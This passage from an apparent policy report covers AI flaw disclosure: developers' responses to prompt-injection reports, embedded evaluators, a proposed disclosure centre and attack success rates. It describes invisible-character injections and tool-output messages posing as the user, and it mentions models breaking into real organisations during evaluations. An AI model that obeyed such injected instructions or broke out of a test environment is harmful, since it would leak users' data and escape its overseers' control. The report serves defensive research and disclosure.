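Because they had access to successive versions, the same specialists could check whether a repair had worked and what it had missed. They also had direct contact with engineers, which at Anthropic was daily at critical times. A bounty hunter may wait weeks for an answer, and may learn of a repair only after it has been made, as Radware did with ShadowLeak. Anthropic still values public bounties because they bring in many varied reports, and it relies on the specialists to find subtle attacks that require deep knowledge of the system.

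The objection to such arrangements is that outsiders have to take the results on trust. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, and the institutes' statements add little. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the institute's access to non-public tools and refers readers to the companies for details. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, does the same. Beaumont (2025), the UK institute's director, says in *Our 2025 year in review* that the biosecurity work with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreak paths, but does not say how many the companies repaired.

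Neither company lists the flaws that remained open or gives success rates before and after the repairs. The institutes have no product to sell, which makes them more credible than a developer reporting on itself. But the arrangement is voluntary, so they need the companies' goodwill to continue. Developers have good reasons to keep the attacks themselves secret, especially in biology, but they could publish the number of reports, repair dates, the number of flaws still open and the results on unseen variants without revealing how to carry out an attack.

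### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In principle, these evaluators could check a repair against internal records instead of relying on the company's summary. The two companies have carried out the promise very differently.

Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic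 can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

That is a change from earlier practice. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information could appear in it. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

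Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture has a conflict of interest. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

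OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

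The terms give less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under rules that limited their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article cites come from the published terms. The article also notes that the three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had only six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

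Apollo obtained some protection for its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

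In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept its September promise. He quotes three safety researchers, recently fired by OpenAI, who see the agreements as a retreat from that promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that OpenAI's chief executive had already publicly promised. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans broader work with METR and Transluce, but it and METR have not yet agreed on the scope of the next assessment.

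Thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The announced tasks do not include checking whether the company repaired the flaws that outsiders had reported. An evaluator could check this with fairly modest access by sampling closed reports, finding the change engineers made for each, and running the original attack and some new variants on the current product.

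## Telling other developers and the public, and protecting those who report

A repair protects only the people who use the repaired product. In the agent competitions, attacks that beat one model often worked on others, so someone also has to tell the other developers. The first developer to hear of a flaw has little reason to warn them, because a warning takes staff time, reveals a weakness and helps a competitor. The tester may not know whom else to warn. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who spot a problem in one model don't look across all the other vendors, or the companies that build on their models, to see who shares it.

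Publication is harder to time as well. A tester who finds a flaw in one product can wait for the repair, but if the flaw affects ten, the first developer to announce a repair may alert attackers while the other nine products are still exposed. Even a vague warning can help attackers find the flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays the account of someone who knew only roughly what a flaw in open-source software was about, and whose AI agents found it before the public patch. Attackers can't inspect most commercial AI models in the same way because the models are closed, but they can still try thousands of prompts.

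### How developers answered one researcher

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who had earlier reported the data theft flaw in Copilot, published a series about flaws in AI products on his blog, Embrace The Red. *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, mostly about *coding agents*, which write and run code for their users. Several of these agents had the same flaw: their models followed instructions written in characters that people can't see.

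Rehberger had told all the major model developers about these characters, and had told most of them at least 16 months earlier. By his account, only OpenAI blocked the characters in its models or API, which also protected other companies' products that used its models. As far as he knew, Anthropic did not plan to do the same, so each company building on Claude had to remove the characters itself. That September, FireTail found that the Claude assistant did block them, possibly because Anthropic's app cleaned the text first.

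The makers of the coding agents responded very differently to the same report:

- Sourcegraph heard about the flaw in its agent, Amp, on June 14, 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, it quickly repaired the flaw, apparently by removing the characters.
- Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 34 days, partly because its reporting channels weren't ready. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger wrote to an email address on the project's page on July 5. AWS sent him to HackerOne, where Amazon's AI products were out of scope, and needed several more days to add this one.
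- Windsurf acknowledged the report of May 30 within days and then stopped answering. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* adds that the company contacted Rehberger once he had begun publishing the series, and said it was working on repairs.
- Google had accepted the underlying problem in Gemini as a valid bug in February 2024. Rehberger reported on May 26, 2025 that it also affected Jules, Google's coding agent. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* shows the attack still working on August 15, 81 days after that report and almost 18 months after the first one.

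Rehberger also reported several ways to steal data through Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition. According to Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Cognition acknowledged the April 6 report after a few days but did not answer his later questions, and he published after more than 120 days. On its reporting page, Cognition promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours but sets no deadline for repairs.

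The software developer Simon Willison found that an alarming number of companies had not repaired a flaw within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger gave them (Willison 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). He thought most of these repairs would have made the tools much less useful. This is plausible for an agent that needs internet access, but removing invisible characters would barely affect users. Rehberger suspected that some companies didn't know how to handle such reports.

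Two security firms had similar trouble with Windsurf. HiddenLayer (2025) told Windsurf on August 1 that hidden text in a project file could make the agent send a user's secrets to an attacker. It wrote again two weeks later and published on October 17 without having received a reply. Tenable (2025) suggested a repair for a separate flaw in early September, then had to remind Windsurf twice in October that it was about to publish. Rehberger got a response only after he had published. Companies that respond only to published reports give testers a reason to skip private reporting.

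These cases come from a few testers who chose the products themselves, so they can't show how often developers stay silent. Larger counts have the same weakness. The security firm Mindgard says on its *Disclosures* page that it has reported 156 vulnerabilities to 24 vendors, which accepted 132 and patched 98, or 63% of those reported. Some of the rest may have been reported too recently to be patched. A developer can also respond differently to different reports. In April 2025, Tenable reported a way to steal personal data through Gemini, and Google confirmed receipt the next day and paid a bounty within a week.

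### The proposal for a coordination centre

*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for sending one report to everyone affected. The paper led to the FLARE-AI form. Its 34 authors come from universities, AI companies, security firms and charities. Some work for HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which would probably gain customers if developers adopted the system.

Under the proposal, testers would file standard reports and follow *rules of engagement*: test only systems that are in scope, avoid harming real users, protect people's privacy, and give developers a chance to repair a flaw before making it public. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of safety problems as well as security bugs. They would also offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against a tester unless there is evidence that the tester broke the rules.

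The third part is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel explain that it would pass each report to the developers of affected models, the companies that build products on them, the sites that host them and, where relevant, training data suppliers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the publication date and help handle requests for more time. It could therefore warn competitors without relying on the first developer's goodwill.

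A centre like this would attract attackers because it would hold details of flaws that many companies had not yet repaired. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by keeping no copy of a report by default, but a coordinator needs records to negotiate a disclosure date. The centre could reduce the damage from a theft by storing working attacks separately from their descriptions and deleting the attacks once the flaws are repaired. The CERT Coordination Center already accepts the risk of theft for conventional software. Developers' inboxes and bounty platforms also hold such reports, though none of them covers the whole industry.

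Some developers may fear that a dated report will later prove in court that they knew about a flaw. Refusing reports gives them only limited protection, because the tester can publish the flaw along with the date of the attempt to report it. Some may also worry that exchanging information with competitors breaks competition law, a problem lawyers can solve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its legal arrangements let members share information about flaws while complying with competition law.

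The hardest objection to answer is that "good faith" has no precise meaning, so a criminal who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. The proposal therefore judges testers on their conduct instead of their motives. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance similarly rules out research for extortion, tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and refers disputes to common best practice in security research. That settles the easy cases, but AI safety research has fewer established practices to refer to, so people could reasonably disagree about, for example, whether a tester may publish a working jailbreak after the developer has declined to repair it.

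### What existing organisations do with a report

The CERT Coordination Center comes closest to the proposed centre. It passes FLARE-AI reports on to affected companies, and it can also assign a CVE number and publish a *vulnerability note*, a public notice about the flaw. It works with Carnegie Mellon's AI Security Incident Response Team, which the university set up in 2023. Carnegie Mellon gave no figures for AI reports or repair times when it announced the link with FLARE-AI in July 2026.

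The Frontier Model Forum exchanges information only among companies. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named the six members in testimony to the US Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the agreement, a company that warns a competitor can expect warnings in return. But the agreement is voluntary, and an outside tester can use it only by persuading a member to pass the report on.

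The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, mentions collections of jailbreaks among the material members have shared. It gives no examples and doesn't state how many flaws were shared or how many led to repairs. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, which would help with transferable flaws because many of the affected models come from developers outside the group.

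The AI Incident Database mainly records harm that has already happened. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases, and editors review and label them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), an earlier version of the study of vendors' policies, counted 1,130 incidents in the database by December 2024. Most of the incidents it examined involved harmful content, while vendors' policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The database is useful for finding such gaps, but an entry doesn't commit any developer to a repair.

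MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks is similarly meant to help defenders learn to recognise known techniques. MITRE's CVE list covers AI better than it did when Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems. At least three of the flaws in Rehberger's series, in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor, received one. The Windsurf flaw that Tenable reported also received one, with a CVSS 3 score of only 3.5 (Low), according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025).

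Coverage is still uneven. A flaw in Copilot and another in Amazon Q Developer both let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. The Copilot flaw has a CVE number, but Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that AWS issued none when it patched the flaw in its product. AWS also told Rehberger that it would not publish a notice about the invisible characters. It eventually published one on October 7, 2025, two months after the repair. That bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), refers to his posts. A company relying on the CVE list to decide which agents to update could have missed both Amazon flaws.

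The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which pays for the CVE programme, wants AI companies to take a larger part in it. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the agency's vulnerability coordination, said so in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In August she said at DEF CON that her team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, a clear increase from a year earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Any new centre for AI flaws would compete for the same specialists.

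### A timetable for three developers

An invented example shows how coordination works when one company stays silent. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each make an AI assistant, and a tester discovers that hidden text in a shared document can make all three assistants send the document to a stranger.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tester sends all three companies the same report, proposes to publish on day 90, and asks a coordinator for help |
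| 3 | Alder and Birch confirm the flaw; Cedar doesn't reply |
| 10 | The tester tries Cedar's support desk and a member of its security staff |
| 21 | The coordinator contacts Cedar's managers |
| 35 | Alder repairs the flaw and agrees not to announce it yet |
| 70 | Birch shows the coordinator a partly working repair and asks for two more weeks |
| 75 | The coordinator moves publication to day 104 and sends all three companies a draft of the notice |
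| 100 | Birch releases its repair, and the tester confirms that the attack now fails on both products |
| 104 | The tester and the coordinator publish the notice; Cedar still hasn't replied |

The tester names a publication date in the first message so that a company can't delay publication just by ignoring the message. Birch gets an extension because it can show progress. If the tester also gave extra time to companies that didn't reply, Cedar could control the date for everyone by staying silent.

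Publishing puts Cedar's users at risk, since attackers can then look for the flaw. But the notice also tells those users that they are exposed and how to protect themselves, for example by turning off the assistant's access to shared documents. The notice should describe the type of attack and leave out the working attack text. As with Windsurf, publication may get a response from Cedar when private messages have failed.

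Waiting longer is also risky. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck on conventional software in the first half of 2026. Of the flaws known to have been exploited, about 23% were exploited on or before the day of disclosure. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack had fallen from 120 days to 80. Most flaws are never exploited, and AI products may follow a different pattern. But Cedar's users could already be under attack on day 104, and they would have no warning if the flaw were kept quiet.

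If all three assistants ran on the same model, the tester should also tell the model's developer. That company might be able to block the hidden text for every product at once, as OpenAI did with invisible characters. A jailbreak that no developer can fully repair fits the timetable less well, because the patch may never come. The coordinator could then set a date for publishing the type of attack and the available protections, and keep the working prompts private indefinitely.

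### The legal position of testers

A tester who follows such a timetable may still face legal trouble. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and also allows companies to sue. Restrictive terms of service can make it unclear what a tester has permission to do. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the act over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy applies to security research, which may not include testing for racial bias or bad medical advice.

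Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that their company, HackerOne, has urged the department to protect good-faith AI research in the same way. The company has also supported an exemption from copyright law for this work.

A developer can also ban a tester's account without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Safety testers are especially at risk of a ban because their prompts look like an attacker's. If each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of a ban, as in the earlier example, a tester who fails 20 times has an 88% chance of losing the account. Better monitoring makes a ban more likely, so it increases independent testers' need for permission in advance.

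Many safe harbours cover only security. IBM (2025), for instance, defines good-faith research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that did not. Overall, about a fifth of the 264 vendors in the study offered such terms. These promises usually depend on the researcher staying within scope, and vendors treated jailbreaks as in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 90% for flaws described in conventional security terms.

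HackerOne (2026) published a broader framework in January, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, promises not to take legal action, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also promises to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. CyberScoop reports that the framework extends to AI safety and unintended behaviour, so it could cover testers whom a security policy leaves out.

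The promise applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. In the three-company example, the tester would need the promise from Alder, Birch and Cedar, and perhaps from the maker of the underlying model. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted these terms.

As of late 2026, no major developer appears to have promised this protection for all good-faith safety research. The clearest permission comes from individual programmes. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of some kinds of agent misuse, and Anthropic lets approved testers attack its biology safeguards. Neither programme gives comparable assurance to someone who studies sycophancy through an ordinary account. A developer can't waive the criminal law, so no safe harbour would protect a tester who keeps child sexual abuse material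 as evidence.

### What the law requires of developers

New AI laws mostly require developers to tell the authorities about incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes such reporting as one-way, usually from industry to an authority, within a set time after the event. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's 2025 frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

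Neither law gives outside testers a general right to an answer. A flaw that has harmed nobody would usually not trigger the developer's duty to report an incident. If a tester's findings reveal that harm has already occurred, the developer may have to inform the authorities by a deadline. California also lets members of the public report critical incidents, but to the state office rather than the developer.

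The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to protecting testers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators access and not to retaliate against them for testing within set rules. They also agree not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. These terms cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so someone who finds a flaw through an ordinary account can't rely on them.

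A law can require companies to deal with outside reports. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical-device companies to run coordinated disclosure programmes. A similar rule for AI would affect the 36% of vendors that have no reporting channel, though a company could comply and still reject most of the reports.

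## Whether reporting reduces harm

A developer could answer every report on time and still leave its users no safer, for example if its repairs don't last or attackers move to another company's product. *Measures of activity* count actions such as filing reports, paying bounties and releasing repairs. *Measures of effect* track results, such as how often attacks still succeed and how many users are harmed.

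Figures on activity are easier to find than figures on effects, and can be mistaken for them. Beaumont credits the UK AISI's 2025 agent competition with identifying 62,000 vulnerabilities. These were successful attempts to make one of 22 models break one of 44 rules, an average of 64 for each combination of model and rule. The total doesn't show how many separate flaws the attempts exposed or how many were repaired.

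| Measure | Kind | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Reports rewarded and money paid | Activity | Totals from several companies, usually without the rejected reports |
| Days to repair | Activity | Individual cases, often from the tester's own timeline |
| Success rate of attacks on a new model | Effect | Detailed figures from Anthropic, fewer from OpenAI |
| Success rate of a reported attack before and after its repair | Effect | Very little; for Fable 5, Anthropic gives only the rate after the repair |
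| Incidents per million users | Effect | Apparently nothing from any major developer |

Counting incidents would be the most direct way to measure harm, but a hijacked agent may leave no sign in its final message, so users may not notice the hijacking or report it. Attack success rates are an imperfect substitute. If a repair halves the success rate and attackers respond by sending twice as many malicious emails, they will hijack as many agents as before.

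### A chain of four conditions

For a report to prevent harm, a tester has to find the flaw before an attacker exploits it and then report it. The developer has to accept the report and make a repair that holds. Suppose testers find half of all flaws in time and report 60% of those. Developers accept half of the reports, and 70% of the resulting repairs hold. These figures are invented, and each applies only to the flaws that passed the step before:

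0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105

If all flaws are equally harmful, reporting averts about a tenth of the potential harm, even though none of the four steps looks disastrous on its own. The next table shows the effect of improving one step by ten percentage points.

| Change | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| Testers find 60% of flaws in time | 12.6% |
| Testers report 70% of what they find | 12.3% |
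| Developers accept 60% of reports | 12.6% |
| 80% of repairs hold | 12.0% |
| All four improvements together | 20.2% |

An improvement of the same size helps most at the weakest steps, and improving all four steps nearly doubles the harm averted. But a gain at one step can cause a loss at another. If higher bounties raised the share of flaws that testers report from 60% to 90%, but the extra checking cut the share of reports accepted from 50% to 33%, reporting would still avert only about a tenth of the harm.

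Some real figures exist for the later steps. Vendors accepted 85% of the vulnerabilities that Mindgard reported and patched 74% of those they accepted. Using these two figures instead of the invented ones raises the estimated share of harm averted to 19%. That is probably too high for most testers, since Mindgard is a professional firm and a patch may fail.

The closest evidence for the first step is an analogy with ordinary software. By VulnCheck's count, about 77% of the flaws known to have been exploited had their first confirmed attack after the day of disclosure, so defenders had at least some chance to act first. The figure leaves out attacks that nobody detected.

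The chain also assumes that attackers stopped by repairs give up. If 40% of them succeeded with another company's model instead, the share of harm averted would fall from 10.5% to about 6%.

### The same tests on older and newer models

The best published evidence on the effect of reporting comes from running the same test on an older model and its successor. Dziemian and colleagues did this with attacks from their competition. Anthropic's *system card* for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives similar figures. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for Opus 5 and its competitors. VentureBeat compares scores that OpenAI published. *INFUSE* (2026) is a new benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

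| Older and newer model | Test | Success rate, older | Success rate, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Attacks from the first injection competition, one run each | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 | Live competition with new scenarios | 1.41% | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 20.8% | 20.0% |
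| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | *INFUSE*, with a language model as judge | 26.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4-thinking, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's known attacks on connectors | 0.2% | 3.7% |

Only the two rows that use Gray Swan's benchmark can be compared with each other, because the other tests differ too much. Most of the newer models did better than their predecessors, but GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved and GPT-5.5 got worse. OpenAI publishes a robustness score, which fell from 0.998 to 0.963 with GPT-5.5. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the failure rates in the table, so GPT-5.5 failed about 18 times as often as the earlier model on attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Unless OpenAI made the test harder, GPT-5.5 lost some of the earlier model's protection. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting injection in coding tasks.

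### Why the Gemini result doesn't prove that reports work

The fall from 45% to 16% is weak evidence that reporting reduces harm, because Google had little or no time to train Gemini 3 Pro on the results of the competition. Competitors found attacks that worked on many models, and most of those attacks failed on Gemini 3 Pro, Google's next model. Google released it in November 2025, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* dates the competition to the last quarter of that year.

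The comparison also favoured the newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, in two ways. First, 344 of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran were included because they had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This explains only part of the gap between the two models. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 862 of the other 2,335 (37%) must also have succeeded against it, compared with at most 18% against Gemini 3 Pro. Second, competitors could adapt their attacks to any of the 13 original models, but nobody had adapted one to Gemini 3 Pro. The effect of this second advantage is harder to quantify.

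A model's settings can also change its results when no flaw has been repaired. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed on 30% of the attacks with step-by-step reasoning and 35% without it. The researchers ran each attack only once per model. The vendors' filters were also off, so the test couldn't detect improvements in them.

A developer could isolate the effect of reports by giving its engineers a random half of the reported attack families and withholding the other half until the next model was ready. Suppose the attack success rate then fell from 45% to 10% for the families the engineers had seen, and from 45% to 16% for the rest. General progress would account for 29 points of the 35-point drop in the first group, and the reports for the other six. No developer appears to have published such an experiment.

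### Results from later rounds

Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition. The Beam report lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Much of the public information about these rounds comes from the developers' own documents, which makes it hard to track the same measure from one round to the next.

Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes a one-week round with 11 new scenarios, held around the time of Fable 5's suspension in June. Success rates ranged from 0.19% to 14.29%, compared with 0.5% to 8.5% in the first competition. The models and scenarios had changed, so the wider range doesn't show whether AI agents in general became more or less secure.

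Comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 within that round is more useful. The competitors attacked both models in the same scenarios without knowing which was which, and they could adapt to the new model. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario per model, so nobody could inflate the total by reusing a text that worked. The success rate fell by a factor of about seven from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and in coding tasks it fell from 3.3% to 0.1%. Anthropic tested its models without their extra product safeguards, so the improvement came from the model itself. The card doesn't show how much of the improvement came from earlier attack data.

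Giving a developer attack data isn't enough to make its next model safer. Anthropic and OpenAI were both due to receive the first competition's attacks on their own models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks then succeeded almost two thirds less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol was about as vulnerable as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's own tests rank three of its models in the opposite order from the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. In the Gray Swan results, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A developer that chose its test after seeing both sets of results could present either Sol or Luna as the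 safest of the three.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is bad at following instructions of any kind. In the *INFUSE* tests, the small GPT-5-Nano had a rate of 8.4%, lower than either of the larger OpenAI models in the table. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is a clearer example. In the Beam report, it completed few tasks even when nobody was attacking it, so its low rate is partly due to how often it did nothing.

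### Attackers who keep trying

The protection users get from a given success rate depends on how many times an attacker can try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. One attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the figure for 100 attempts would be:

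1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ = 99%

The real figure is lower, probably because the model resisted almost every attempt in some scenarios and gave way quickly in others, a difference that a single average hides. A repair could also perform very well against first attempts and still do little to stop someone who can keep trying.

Persistence also makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed. An earlier VentureBeat comparison of developers' disclosures cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security firm Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's system card for the model had no comparable measure.

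Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. With only 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3%, and Anthropic designed the test itself.

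Willison (2026) makes a similar point about a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. He accepts that recent training makes such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

### Known attacks that still work

Some attacks keep working on certain products long after other developers have learned to block them. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and used its software to recombine these into several hundred thousand prompts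 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

With FAR.AI's tools, finding an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The search cost less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. An expert could probably do better than these tools alone, and for some models expert help produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

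Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type with an existing defence, and people could find the ingredients of some attacks on public forums in about 15 minutes. For these flaws, the first two steps in the chain had already worked, at least for the general type of attack. The failure came later, when some developers didn't adopt defences their competitors were already using.

The two companies whose models held up had also worked closely with government testers and offered bounties for universal jailbreaks. Outside testing may have improved their safeguards, or the companies may simply have spent more on safety in general. Their repairs also do less to protect the public when other models are easier to jailbreak, since anyone who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok.

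Progress against prompt injection has been similarly uneven. Reflection, the developer of Beam, tested 11 models with one fixed attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers published in 2024. The attack places a message in a tool's output and presents it as coming from the user. In one of Reflection's two tests, it still succeeded against the open-weight models Inkling 1T (43% of episodes) and GPT-OSS-120B (33%). It succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash in 18% of episodes, but in none of 949 episodes against its successor, V4.1 Flash.

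Reflection then added a short standing instruction telling the models to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any commands in them. The success rate fell to 1% for Inkling and 5% for GPT-OSS, and the models performed about as well as before on their ordinary tasks. Anyone who builds a product on such a model can therefore block this attack with little effort, provided they know about it. Reflection notes that the results cover one fixed attack, not attackers who adapt to the defence.

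### Findings that stay private

Developers often publish too little for outsiders to tell whether a finding led to an improvement. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single figure for prompt injection. OpenAI added injection results for GPT-5.6 on August 3, 2026, more than five weeks after that model's card first appeared. Anthropic publishes far more, but its breakdown of the June competition by type of task covers only the five best models, so people who use the others can't see where those models are weak.

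Reflection reports that it fed failures from earlier rounds of outside testing into Beam's training. The testing involved 1,500 hours of work through two contractors, Handshake and Mercor. Reflection doesn't report how many of the failures the training removed, so the hours show only how much testing was done. A table of attack success rates before and after each round would show the effect without revealing any of the attacks.

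### When testing causes harm or stops

Outside testing can put people at risk. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. In a late-August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's "increased uncertainty" after Anthropic and others disclosed such incidents.

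Halting the tests was a reasonable response to agents escaping onto real systems, but during a halt, outsiders can't find the flaws those tests would have revealed. In the invented example, if a halt cut the share of flaws that testers find in time from 50% to 25%, reporting would avert about 5% of the harm instead of 10.5%. Developers can avoid this trade-off by isolating test systems properly before an evaluation starts.

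The government's response to the one jailbreak in the Amazon report had a similar side effect. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the export controls, so other outsiders could not look for different flaws in them during Gray Swan's June competition.

### Harms that are hard to score

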